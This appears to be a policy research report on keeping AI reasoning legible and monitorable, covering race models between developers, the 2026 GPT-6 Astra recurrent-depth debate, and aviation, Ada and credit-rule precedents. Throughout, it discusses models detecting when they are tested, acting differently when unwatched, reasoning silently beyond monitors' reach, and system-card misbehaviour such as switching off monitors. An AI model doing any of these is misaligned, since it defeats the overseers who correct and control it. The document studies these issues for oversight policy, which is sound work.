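An excellent test result therefore can't make up for the lack of an appeals process. The conditions apply to each use separately because AI abilities are uneven. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve a task beyond its abilities.

There is evidence that understanding a model isn't enough to make it safe. In one clinical setting, researchers could detect signs of a hazard inside a model much more reliably than the model acted on them in its answers, a gap of 53 percentage points.

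Konrad and colleagues rated how well existing rules meet the conditions in several fields. The ratings are their own judgments and not measurements.

| Field (mainly US rules) | Strongest conditions | Weakest conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Approval for a specific use, independent checks | Monitoring after release |
| Credit | Approval for a specific use, responsibility, appeals | Monitoring after release |
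| Employment | Approval for a specific use | Withdrawal |
| Self-driving vehicles and infrastructure | Monitoring after release | Appeals by people outside the vehicle or company |
| Criminal justice | A responsible institution | Independent checks, monitoring, appeals, withdrawal |

This is a serious objection to counting all of the example's 8 as a benefit of legibility. E should include only what legibility adds to good external checks. If testing, monitoring and appeals could deliver 5 of the 8 without a legible design, E would be 3. Legibility would then be worth 9 to society but cost 10, so the firm would be right to refuse it.

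However, the evidence doesn't show that the alternative works well enough to replace legibility. A 2024 review that Konrad and colleagues cite looked at 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration and found a plan to study the device after release for only 62 (9%). Medicine is one of the better-regulated fields, yet most of its AI devices apparently lack one of the six conditions. The 53-point gap shows that understanding doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but it doesn't measure how many faults outside checks would miss.

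The comparison with surgeons also has limits. If one surgeon has a dangerous habit, most other surgeons don't share it, whereas every copy of a model does. Surgeons also can't easily tell which of their operations are tests, but models sometimes can. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from real use with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guesswork and people scored 0.92. They accept that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims. Calibrated verification therefore greatly reduces E for a system that reads X-rays, whose answers doctors can check against later diagnoses, but much less for an agent that might behave differently when it thinks nobody is watching.

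### When the developer bears the harm itself

A few very large developers build the most advanced models, and a disaster would hurt them too. It could bring strict new laws, frighten away customers and force them to stop training. Such a developer may count part of E as its own. If it bears a share k of the harm that legibility would prevent, it chooses legibility when

B + kE ≥ C

In the worked example, k must be at least (10 − 6) ÷ 8, or 50%, so a developer that bore half of the external harm would need no payment or penalty.

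Economists have found the same pattern elsewhere. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models companies that replace workers with AI and so reduce what those workers can spend. Each company bears only part of the lost demand, and in the model the problem is most severe in industries with many small companies rather than a dominant one. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors that gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. They apply the idea to powerful states, but it could also fit a developer with half the market.

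The size of the developer matters most for harms that would damage the whole industry. OpenAI stopped work on its main model after the Hugging Face attack, so it clearly had reasons of its own to prevent another one. But a large developer doesn't bear half the loss when a city wrongly denies a tenant support, or when voters can no longer tell how their government works. It may even profit from an institution's dependence on its systems. And in a disaster, it can't lose more than it is worth. Market concentration therefore strengthens the case for leaving accident prevention to developers, but does little to protect courts and voters.

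### What could be measured

Nobody has a good estimate of E, and C is uncertain too. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, written later by someone who had worked with Delaney on options for preserving readable reasoning, says the case for policy seemed "less of a clear win" than when the project began. It calls for research into how much developers would save by switching to latent reasoning. Without better figures, a penalty could easily be too small to work or large enough to force firms into a wasteful design.

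*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls a system for reporting harmful events a critical first step towards weighing the benefits and costs of regulation. Aviation shows what such a system needs. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), specialist teams investigate aircraft accidents and publish detailed findings, and much of the industry's improvement in safety came from these shared records. AI incident databases cover many industries but lack such investigators. Their entries can show that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but seldom whether readable reasoning would have let anyone stop it.

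With proper investigations, a rough estimate of this part of E would be

incidents × extra share prevented × average harm to outsiders

Suppose there are 200 serious incidents a year, and a monitor that reads reasoning prevents an additional 10% of them compared with one that sees only actions. If each incident costs outsiders $500,000, this part of E is $10 million a year. Developers can already estimate the additional share prevented. OpenAI found that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, and Davies and Bearman include this improvement among the indicators they want developers to publish. When they checked, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all the indicators. The results would also have to come from realistic cases, since a monitor that works in a test may not work as well in real incidents.

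Researchers could measure the benefit to courts by planting known errors in an AI system's decisions, giving judges the case files with or without the system's reasoning, and comparing how often and how quickly each group found the errors. The Frontier Model Forum could measure the benefit of knowledge that carries over between firms by counting how often one member's warning led another to fix a fault, without revealing the fault.

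The ability to correct institutions is harder to price. Researchers could add prices to a choice experiment like Carroll and colleagues', or have people bid, as participants in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* did for a privacy label. But both methods are designed for things people buy for themselves. Someone might bid nothing for legible government because other people would pay for it anyway.

Environmental economists avoid this problem by asking people how they would vote on a tax that everyone would pay. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, a survey for the state of Alaska estimated that the typical American household would pay about $31 to prevent another such spill, or $2.8 billion nationwide. Economists still argue about such figures because nobody in the survey had to pay. Answers about AI would be even less reliable, since most people have seen an oil spill on television but have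 little idea what losing influence over AI-run institutions would be like.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking people's loss of influence, for instance through the share of income that goes to human labour. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for smaller signs in people's real conversations with AI. It argues that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone before autonomous agents do, and that important work could drift away from human values if the AI distorts those teams' judgment. Both kinds of evidence could show that people are losing influence, but not how much of that influence legibility could preserve.

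For rare disasters, calculating how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost makes more sense than trying to measure it. Suppose legibility costs a developer $40 million a year more than it brings in. If it lowers the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 25,000, it pays for itself, even if it has no other benefit to society. Nobody could confirm or rule out an effect that small from accident records, so experts would have to judge whether it is plausible from near misses and from how well monitors perform in tests.

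## What happens when one developer gives up some legibility

A developer deciding whether to spend $40 million a year on legibility has to guess what its rivals will do. If they skip the expense, they can charge less or release a better model, and the developer that spends the money may lose more than the $40 million.

### A game for two developers

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, both sell models with readable reasoning, and each earns 3 units of profit. If Alder alone switches to a cheaper, unreadable design, it wins some of Birch's customers, so Alder earns 4 and Birch earns 1. If both switch, neither has an advantage, and both lose the readable text that helped them with debugging and monitoring, so each earns 2.

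Alder does better by switching, whatever Birch does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if Birch keeps its reasoning readable, and 2 instead of 1 if Birch doesn't. Birch faces the same choice, so both switch and earn 2 each, when they would have earned 3 each if neither had switched. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose that customers or courts penalise a developer for dropping readable reasoning. Switching gains Alder 1 in either case, so a penalty above 1 makes keeping readable reasoning the better choice, while a smaller penalty still leaves Alder better off switching.

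| Alder's choice | Alder earns if Birch keeps | Alder earns if Birch drops |
|---|---|---|
| Keep readable reasoning | 3 | 1 |
| Drop it, no penalty | 4 | 2 |
| Drop it, penalty of 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Drop it, penalty of 1.5 alone but 0.5 if both drop | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The last row is probably the most realistic. Customers can leave a developer over unreadable reasoning only if another developer still offers readable reasoning, and a court is less likely to call a design careless once the whole industry uses it. In this case, Alder should do whatever it expects Birch to do. With these figures, it should keep its reasoning readable if it thinks Birch is more than 50% likely to do the same. Even a false rumour that Birch has already switched could therefore start a race.

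### Older models of the same problem

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a harsher race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each picks a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Every unit of safety costs a unit of capability. The team with the most capability left wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. If two teams can see each other's abilities, the leader chooses

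s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

Δ is the size of the leading team's lead. The letter e stands for enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind a rival winning safely and 1 if it finds that as bad as a disaster. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, it accepts 40%. If the leader were more careful, the team behind would prefer to cut its own safety and overtake.

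Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks on average when they know more about one another's capabilities. This suggests that news of a rival's breakthrough is dangerous. It doesn't count against publishing monitorability scores, because their model leaves out customers and courts, which could punish a team for a bad score.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield asked when companies would choose to be careful. They argued that market forces help when customers can judge a product's safety and care about it. When customers can't judge safety, or other people bear the harm, companies have a collective action problem. The paper lists five things that make cooperation easier, each of which corresponds to a number in the game. The last column adds examples for readable reasoning.

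| What helps | Change in the game | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The rival is more likely to keep its reasoning readable | Outsiders test every new model |
| Shared gains | The 3 rises | Better monitors make readable text more useful |
| Low exposure | The 1 rises | Large customers stay with the readable model |
| Low advantage | The 4 falls | Courts treat the switch as negligent |
| Shared losses | The 2 falls | One accident would bring strict rules for everyone |

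Trust makes no difference in the original game, because Alder earns more by switching even if it is sure that Birch won't. It starts to matter once the game includes a penalty for switching first.

### From the joint paper to GPT-6 Astra

In July 2025 around 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, published a paper that called monitorability a fragile opportunity. Korbak was the lead author, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a co-author. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the researchers wanted developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results and their limitations in system cards, and weigh monitorability alongside ability before training or releasing a model. They asked developers to "consider" the effects of their decisions, and set no minimum score. That November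 Korbak, by then at OpenAI, named latent reasoning as one of four threats to monitorability in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025).

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* revealed that OpenAI's next model, Astra, used recurrent depth, which lets a model calculate for longer before it writes each word. The article described this as an innovation that improved performance but would make Astra and models like it show less of their thinking. It also said that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself, which many early commenters missed.

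OpenAI released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought (chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Reasoning that showed awareness of a possible test, in the same tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |

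Monitors given only the chain of thought did worse with Astra at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed when it wrote at length. Monitors given only its actions did better than before. But OpenAI's production monitors use both, and monitors of that kind generally did worse in the tests too.

OpenAI justified the release by pointing out that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety limits. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of OpenAI's evidence about Astra's alignment comes from reading its chains of thought, which had become less informative. The objection is weaker for the count of serious flags, because deleting files or switching off a monitor is visible in a model's actions. Astra also suspected more often that it was being tested, which could have improved its behaviour, but it still had about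 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded every case where either model voiced that suspicion.

On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". Pachocki blamed two trends that OpenAI went on to study in November, models' growing control over their reasoning and their growing ability to do without it. Pachocki also blamed the way models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and tools, which developers have to supervise. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't prove a model reliable.

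OpenAI had therefore done most of what the 2025 paper recommended. It ran the tests, published bad results and, by its own account, weighed them before releasing the model. The paper's recommendations allowed it to decide that the gains were worth the loss of legibility.

### The argument over precedent

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim reports. Greenblatt was mainly concerned that once a developer has built a model that loops, it can add loops until the model does nearly all its reasoning silently. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI appeared to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, Kahn (2026) found that several experts worried less about Astra than about rivals copying the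 technique and taking it further. Kahn also mentions a commercial incentive, since businesses were complaining about the cost of the best models and recurrent depth can make a model cheaper to run.

Some critics want a rule against giving up any monitorability for performance. Such a rule is crude, but it is easier to defend than a limit that each company can stretch a bit further than the last. Giving up monitorability may also be hard to reverse. Alex Mallen, whose comments appear in *Astra is hard to monitor*, argued that once large groups of agents communicate in neuralese, a company would lose a great deal by returning to natural language.

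Pachocki answered within hours that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that monitoring was getting harder for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. He also wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". That fear is reasonable in the last version of the game, because a developer that wrongly believes OpenAI has abandoned readable reasoning has less reason to keep its own.

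The reply persuaded some people. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "great news" but wanted companies to go no further until they had better safety tools. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low, but still saw "something of a race to the bottom" and urged him to help set an industry standard.

OpenAI never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders can't check the number that did so much to calm the criticism. Even if the number is right, it shows only that OpenAI had taken a small step, and critics also wanted to know what would stop the next one. OpenAI said it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that its models are aligned. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* noted that the company didn't explain how it might define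 that limit.

If Pachocki is right about the causes, legibility falls whenever a developer improves its base model, so the game needs a different first move. A ban on loops would then not prevent most of the decline, and only a required minimum for measured monitorability would help. *Astra is hard to monitor* calls this the worst case, because OpenAI could at least fix the problem if a mistake in its training had caused it. The essay says greater ability probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the drop was larger than earlier trends implied.

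### What rivals and customers did

There is little public evidence that rivals reacted. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that losing readable reasoning would be "a major tragedy". He was not very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he was worried about a slide towards many loops. This was his personal view and does not commit Google. Anthropic is investing more in reading activations as a hedge against losing written reasoning, but that does not commit it to keeping written reasoning. Neither company is publicly known to have matched OpenAI's use of recurrent depth or to have ruled it out.

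Developers of open-weight models had less need to wait for a precedent, because ByteDance had already published its looped model Ouro and anyone could read how it worked. Astra mattered because a leading company had apparently used the idea in its best product. An agreement among the leading American companies wouldn't bind developers who publish their models elsewhere, and nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded its weights.

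By contrast, a draft code of conduct for Microsoft's own MAI models prohibits them from using neuralese, either to reason or to communicate with other AI systems, according to Scribner. Microsoft AI invited public comment on the draft in September in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). Baronchelli quotes the draft's rationale: "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it".

The draft is the clearest sign that a large company sees some value in promising legibility. For now, though, Microsoft gives up little by making that promise, because it is renouncing a technique it doesn't yet need. The code covers the models Microsoft builds, not those it sells for other developers, and Microsoft's own models aren't the most advanced. Its researchers still study recurrent designs, as in Shen's *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026). That research is compatible with a code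 about products, but it keeps open the option of using such designs later. Microsoft doesn't seem to think voluntary codes are enough either. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) describes a race "being run without rules" and asks governments to make testing of the most advanced models mandatory before release.

As for the penalty in the game, no public report links Astra's fall in monitorability to a lost contract, a lower valuation or more expensive insurance. This isn't conclusive, because companies rarely announce why they changed supplier, and an insurer would probably wait for claims before raising its price. But OpenAI published the bad result on the day it released the model, so buyers didn't have to find it themselves. If they cared a great deal, some sign should have appeared by December.

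OpenAI did face other penalties, including weeks of criticism, some of it from its own staff. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also says the company now monitors all of its customers' use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost". It would have needed much of this monitoring for any model that capable, so only the extra work caused by thinner reasoning counts as a penalty. OpenAI evidently expected these penalties to be smaller overall than the gain from releasing Astra.

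### Could developers agree to stop?

Several OpenAI employees asked for an agreement among developers. Korbak wanted the leading developers to commit jointly to never training an unmonitorable model at the largest scale. Micah Carroll, who works on OpenAI's preparations for self-improving AI, argued that everyone would benefit from shared limits on monitorability. Others at the company disagreed. Joshua Achiam said chains of thought were too brittle a foundation for long-term safety and that organising the industry around them would be a mistake. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a useful tool isn't worth breaking early just because it will break eventually. Shavit's argument is stronger as long as there is no other adequate method, but Achiam's point is a good reason to write any agreement around monitorability in general, so that a developer could meet it with a better method.

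Repetition makes cooperation easier, because developers meet again with every new model. Suppose Alder and Birch each keep their reasoning readable until they discover that the other has stopped, and then drop it for good. Cheating gains Alder 1 on the current model and loses it 1 on every later one. If Alder values each model's profit at δ times the profit of the one before, cheating doesn't pay when

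δ + δ² + δ³ + … ≥ 1

which means δ must be at least 0.5. If Birch takes one model longer to notice, Alder cheats twice before it suffers, and δ must be at least 0.71. Slow verification can therefore sink an agreement that would otherwise hold. So can a belief that the next model will decide the whole race, since profits after that hardly count.

Verification is currently slow and partial. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could see its chain of thought for only two of them. It had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra with an older model. The UK AI Security Institute couldn't complete its tests of how well monitors would work on Astra as an agent. A limit on depth would be simpler to check, because an inspector could count layers and loops, but only with access to an architecture the developer regards as secret. A promise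 not to train on chains of thought is even harder to check. Anthropic has trained on them by accident, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, so an inspector would need the training records too.

Dean Ball, a policy writer now at OpenAI, compared the argument over Astra to people guessing at a public company's finances on social media instead of reading its audited accounts. He wants laws that make independent technical audits routine. Pachocki expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns, but only until governments or auditors can enforce common safety standards. European reporting duties may give one regulator a better view, though they apply to each company separately.

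Competition law is the other obstacle, because an agreement between rivals not to use a more efficient design looks much like what it exists to prevent. The EU's founding treaty specifically prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. AI developers would at least be restricting themselves for the sake of safety. EU law can also exempt an agreement if its benefits reach consumers, it restricts competition no more than necessary, and it leaves real competition in place.

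American courts have been less receptive to safety as a reason for limiting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as a way to prevent cheap, dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Courts usually view joint standards more favorably than bans, particularly when anyone can take part and compliance is voluntary. Companies can also ask the US Justice Department for its view of a plan before they carry it out.

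The legally safest arrangement is therefore a common test whose results each company publishes. A shared minimum score carries more legal risk, and a joint ban on recurrent depth carries the most. But the safer an arrangement is legally, the less effective it is at stopping a race. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests commitments that are "technically not an agreement for legal reasons". Each company could announce its own limit, which is lawful if each really does decide alone, but a company could also withdraw its commitment alone.

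### Telling a race from a shared trend

Astra shows that reputation doesn't always stop a leading developer from releasing a less legible model. But it can't establish that competition caused the decline in legibility, or that other developers will follow. Three months is too short to tell whether they will, since many major releases are further apart than that. OpenAI's choice of architecture also can't explain why the same silent ability was growing in Anthropic's models.

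Better evidence would come from running the same monitorability test on every leading developer's models from before and after September 2026, then comparing models of equal ability. Suppose, with invented figures, that rivals' models used to lose 5 points of monitorability for each step up in ability. If they still lose 5, the decline is a side effect of progress, and Astra's precedent changed little. If they start losing 12, and auditors find that the developers have added loops or stopped protecting the chain of thought, rivals are probably following Astra's precedent. The comparison requires raw reasoning from several competing companies' models, including ones already retired, so the companies would have to start saving it now.

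## What mandated traceability achieved and what AI rules now require

A government could require all AI developers to keep their systems legible, so that rivals wouldn't have to agree to it among themselves. No government has done this for advanced AI, but the US Defense Department once required a readable programming language, and aviation authorities expect companies to link critical aircraft software to its requirements and tests.

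### The Pentagon's one language

By 1974, American military systems used more than 300 programming languages, according to *Status, Costs, and Issues Associated With Defense's Implementation of Ada* (1989), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. Often only the contractor that had written a system could maintain it. The Defense Department commissioned a new language, Ada, and made it a military standard in 1980. Ada's designers put ease of reading ahead of ease of writing because military software stays in service for a long time.

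A 1983 Defense Department policy required Ada for new critical systems. In 1987 a directive extended this to the rest of the department's software, unless another approved language would be more cost-effective. Many projects kept using other languages, so Congress put the requirement into law in 1990. GAO's *Defense Policies and Plans for Implementing Ada* (1991) quotes the act, which said that from June 1991, where cost-effective, "all Department of Defense software shall be written in the programming language Ada" unless an official granted an exemption.

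A project that wanted to use a language other than Ada needed a waiver from senior officials, who approved most requests but received few. *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a National Research Council study that the Defense Department had requested, counted 31 waivers since 1992. Yet in 1994, C, which had never been on the approved list, made up 22% of the critical military code written in conventional high-level languages, compared with 33% for Ada. Some of the C code was older than the rule, but the council concluded that many projects had ignored the waiver process. Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996) noted that no Pentagon official had cracked down on them. Other managers feared that asking for a waiver would look bad, so they used Ada even where it wasn't cost-effective.

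The council recommended keeping the Ada requirement for weapons and other combat software, where the language worked well, and dropping it elsewhere. It also wanted the department to either spend about $15 million a year on Ada tools or abandon the requirement entirely. The official in charge chose to abandon it. In *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, Paige (1997) told the armed services to choose languages on engineering grounds and stop requesting waivers.

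The number of languages in military use fell while the mandate was in force, but the computer industry was also becoming more standardised, so the council couldn't tell how much of the fall was due to the mandate.

### Did Ada save money?

The most detailed evidence for Ada comes from Verdix, a company that sold Ada tools. *Comparing Development Costs of C and Ada* (Zeigler, 1995) analysed the company's records. Verdix had written about half of its main product in each language, and nearly all of its 62 programmers had worked in both, using the same tools and design methods.

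| | C | Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per line | $10.52 | $6.62 |
| Fixes per new feature | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Bugs found by customers, per 1,000 lines | 0.68 | 0.10 |

Ada needed more lines for each feature, so comparing costs by feature is fairer than comparing them by line. Each feature in C cost 1.63 times as much as one in Ada. Readability may explain part of the difference. Ada keeps descriptions of what each part of a program offers in separate files, and programmers wrote more than twice as many comments per line in those files as in the equivalent C files. They used the Ada files to navigate the program, whereas in C they usually went straight to the code.

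Verdix had bet its business on Ada, and Zeigler worked for Rational, the Ada company Verdix had merged into. The C code was also older and included the core of the product. When Zeigler compared only the most expensive parts of the system, Ada's advantage in fixes shrank from about half to a little over a third.

The National Research Council found the study strong for this one product but only suggestive about others. The council also had data on 190 newer projects, which showed fewer defects in Ada but often lower costs in C or C++. Ada cost less for software in airborne and space weapons, at $150 a line compared with $175 for C. At NASA, Ada projects initially cost less than Fortran projects, but the gap closed once the Fortran teams adopted the same methods for reusing code. The council's doubts about the savings are more convincing because its committee included representatives of two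 companies that sold Ada products.

### Why commercial firms mostly stayed away

Few other software companies adopted Ada without being told to, though we would expect many to have done so if it nearly halved development costs. Jones, a researcher cited by the National Research Council, estimated that Ada accounted for 2% of American computer applications.

Early Ada compilers were slow, unreliable and expensive. C compilers were easier to build and were usually available first for each new chip. A survey of more than 2,300 colleges found only 285 that taught Ada, and programmers worried that specialising in it would limit their careers. Vendors of ready-made software components also supplied C interfaces months or years before Ada ones. According to the National Research Council, existing tools and skills were probably the main reason many firms chose C or C++, even when their own technical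 evaluation favoured Ada.

A readable design can therefore lose to a less readable one that more people already use. The mandate couldn't prevent this because it covered only military software, a shrinking share of the market. It may also have made Ada less popular. An executive at Rational told Keller, a trade journalist, that ending the requirement could reduce many engineers' hostility towards the language. Ada still found commercial users in aviation, process control and medical instruments, where a software fault can be very expensive.

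### How aircraft software becomes traceable

Nearly all commercial aircraft software follows a standard called DO-178C, which regulators accept as one way of showing that software is fit to fly. AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?* dates the standard to December 2011 and describes its changes to the core of the previous version, DO-178B, as modest.

DO-178B sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could cause. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) gives the number of objectives for each level.

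| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | The aircraft can't continue flying and land safely | 66 |
| B | A large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to cope | 65 |
| C | A major problem | 57 |
| D | A minor problem | 28 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

One objective is traceability. Suppose software must sound a warning when an aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. Engineers must be able to trace that requirement to the code that meets it and the test that checks it, which exposes requirements that nobody has implemented. They must also be able to trace code back to the requirement that justifies it, which exposes code that could do something nobody asked for. Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development* presents tracing in both directions as an innovation of DO-178C, although the earlier version already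 required links from requirements to code and tests.

### Testing a condition with three inputs

The strictest form of test coverage, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), applies only to Level A (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001, *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*). The tests must show that each input to a decision can change the result by itself.

Suppose the warning should sound if the gear is up (A) or the flaps are wrong (B), and the aircraft is low (C):

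warning = (A or B) and C

Three inputs allow 2³ = 8 combinations. Verifysoft's *Modified condition/decision coverage* uses the same condition to show that testing only two of them, all true and all false, satisfies weaker coverage standards. But a program could pass both tests even if a programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", a dangerous mistake because the warning would then sound only when both the gear and the flaps were wrong.

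MC/DC needs at least four tests:

| Test | Gear up (A) | Flaps wrong (B) | Aircraft low (C) | Warning should sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the gear, tests 2 and 3 only in the flaps, and tests 1 and 4 only in the height. The faulty program fails test 1 because it stays silent when only the gear is up. A decision with ten inputs would need at least 11 such tests, instead of the 1,024 needed to cover every combination.

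This is still a lot of work across a whole aircraft. Hayhurst and Veerhusen report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that many developers in an industry survey found MC/DC difficult and called its cost exorbitant. Vance Hilderman, a consultant who sells help with compliance, has estimated that the whole standard adds roughly 20 to 40% to ordinary development costs, or $2 million to $4 million on a $10 million project. His estimate is a rule of thumb, not a measurement. Manufacturers don't lose sales by doing this work, because their rivals have to do it too.

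### A good record that is hard to explain

The safety record looked excellent for a long time. Rushby said in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. That was still true three years later, when more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) called it "a comforting and surprising result".

Daniels was surprised that nobody had published evidence that the standard works. One analysis of software on the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, found no significant difference in anomalies between Level A and Level B code. Daniels proposed an experiment in which teams would take an existing program, such as the encryption software OpenSSL, check it to each level and compare the number of defects they found with the effort it took.

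Other causes could explain much of the record. Rushby mentions thorough accident investigations, a small number of experienced companies and designs that change slowly. Pilots also correct for faulty automation. When a failed unit upset a Boeing 777 in flight near Perth in 2005, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. A standard that works well in aviation could be much less effective in an industry that releases a new model every few months.

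### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had given the aircraft a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. On both flights, a faulty reading from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots couldn't regain control.

MCAS did what Boeing had specified, but the requirements allowed it to rely on a single sensor and activate repeatedly. Boeing had rated a malfunction as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. Engineers could have traced every line of code to a requirement and a passing test without finding anything wrong. Before the aircraft returned to service in the United States in late 2020, Boeing changed the requirements so that MCAS compared two sensors and didn't keep repeating its command.

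Rushby had already distinguished correct software, which meets its written requirements, from perfect software, which meets the requirements it should have had. In an earlier incident that followed the same pattern, an Airbus A320 ran off the runway at Warsaw in 1993 after its software delayed some of the braking because its sensors hadn't yet detected the landing. Daniels cites this as a case of software correctly implementing an unsafe requirement, and notes that most recorded incidents involving computers on airliners were of this kind.

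Readable AI reasoning has the same limitation. An overseer could follow every step an agent took and still not notice that its instructions were dangerous.

The crashes also weakened the case for letting companies check themselves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on manufacturers' own employees for much of its oversight, and Rushby had defended this practice because those employees know their systems better than outsiders do. A US House committee found in 2020 that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to tell the agency about safety concerns.

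### Reasons for refusing a loan

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, whatever software it used to decide. It isn't enough to say that the applicant's score was too low. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that an algorithm being too complex to understand was no excuse.

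A traditional scorecard makes it easy to explain a rejection. Suppose an applicant needs 100 points and gets 85: 20 out of 60 for paying on time, 35 out of 50 for debt, and 30 out of 40 for length of credit history. The applicant lost the most points for late payments (40) and debt (15), so the lender gives those two reasons. A neural network has no such points, so the lender has to estimate afterward how much each factor contributed, and two estimation methods may give different answers.

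A lender can meet this duty by writing "length of residence" without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. The rule therefore creates demand for reasons, but a lender can supply them without using a model whose design is legible.

A regulator could go further and allow only models simple enough to read in full. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, work out when that would do more harm than good. In their model, a lender whose aims may differ from the regulator's builds a system to predict who will default. For example, the lender may understate the danger of risky loans so that it can make more of them. A simple system leaves little room for such distortion, but it adapts poorly when conditions change.

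Suppose, with invented figures, that everyone expects 10% of risky borrowers to default, but the true rate turns out to be 4 points higher or lower. The simple model keeps predicting 10%. The complex model finds the true rate, and the lender then shades it downwards. Harm grows with the square of the error:

| Rule | Harm if the lender shades by 2 points | Harm if it shades by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
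| Simple models only | 16 | 16 |
| Any model, no audit | 4 | 25 |
| Any model, audit aimed at risky borrowers | 0 | 0 |

Restricting lenders to simple models works worse than leaving them unregulated when the distortion is small compared with the uncertainty. A targeted audit works better than either. An audit that summarises the model's average behaviour works less well than a targeted one, because most borrowers may be safe and the distortion affects only the risky ones.

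The zeros in the table depend on the generous assumptions that the regulator knows which way the lender is tempted to cheat, that the lender cheats in no more ways than the audit can check, and that failing the audit is ruinous. The 2021 paper also left out its results from real credit records while the data provider reviewed them. If Rudin is right that simple models usually predict as well as complex ones on tabular data, the 16 in the table would be much smaller. With a general-purpose AI agent, unlike with the lender, an auditor may not know what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

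### What AI rules require in December 2026

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring legibility. It requires "high-risk" systems, including those used for hiring, credit and medical devices, to record events automatically and to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Companies generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, but EU legislators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, they agreed to move the start from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

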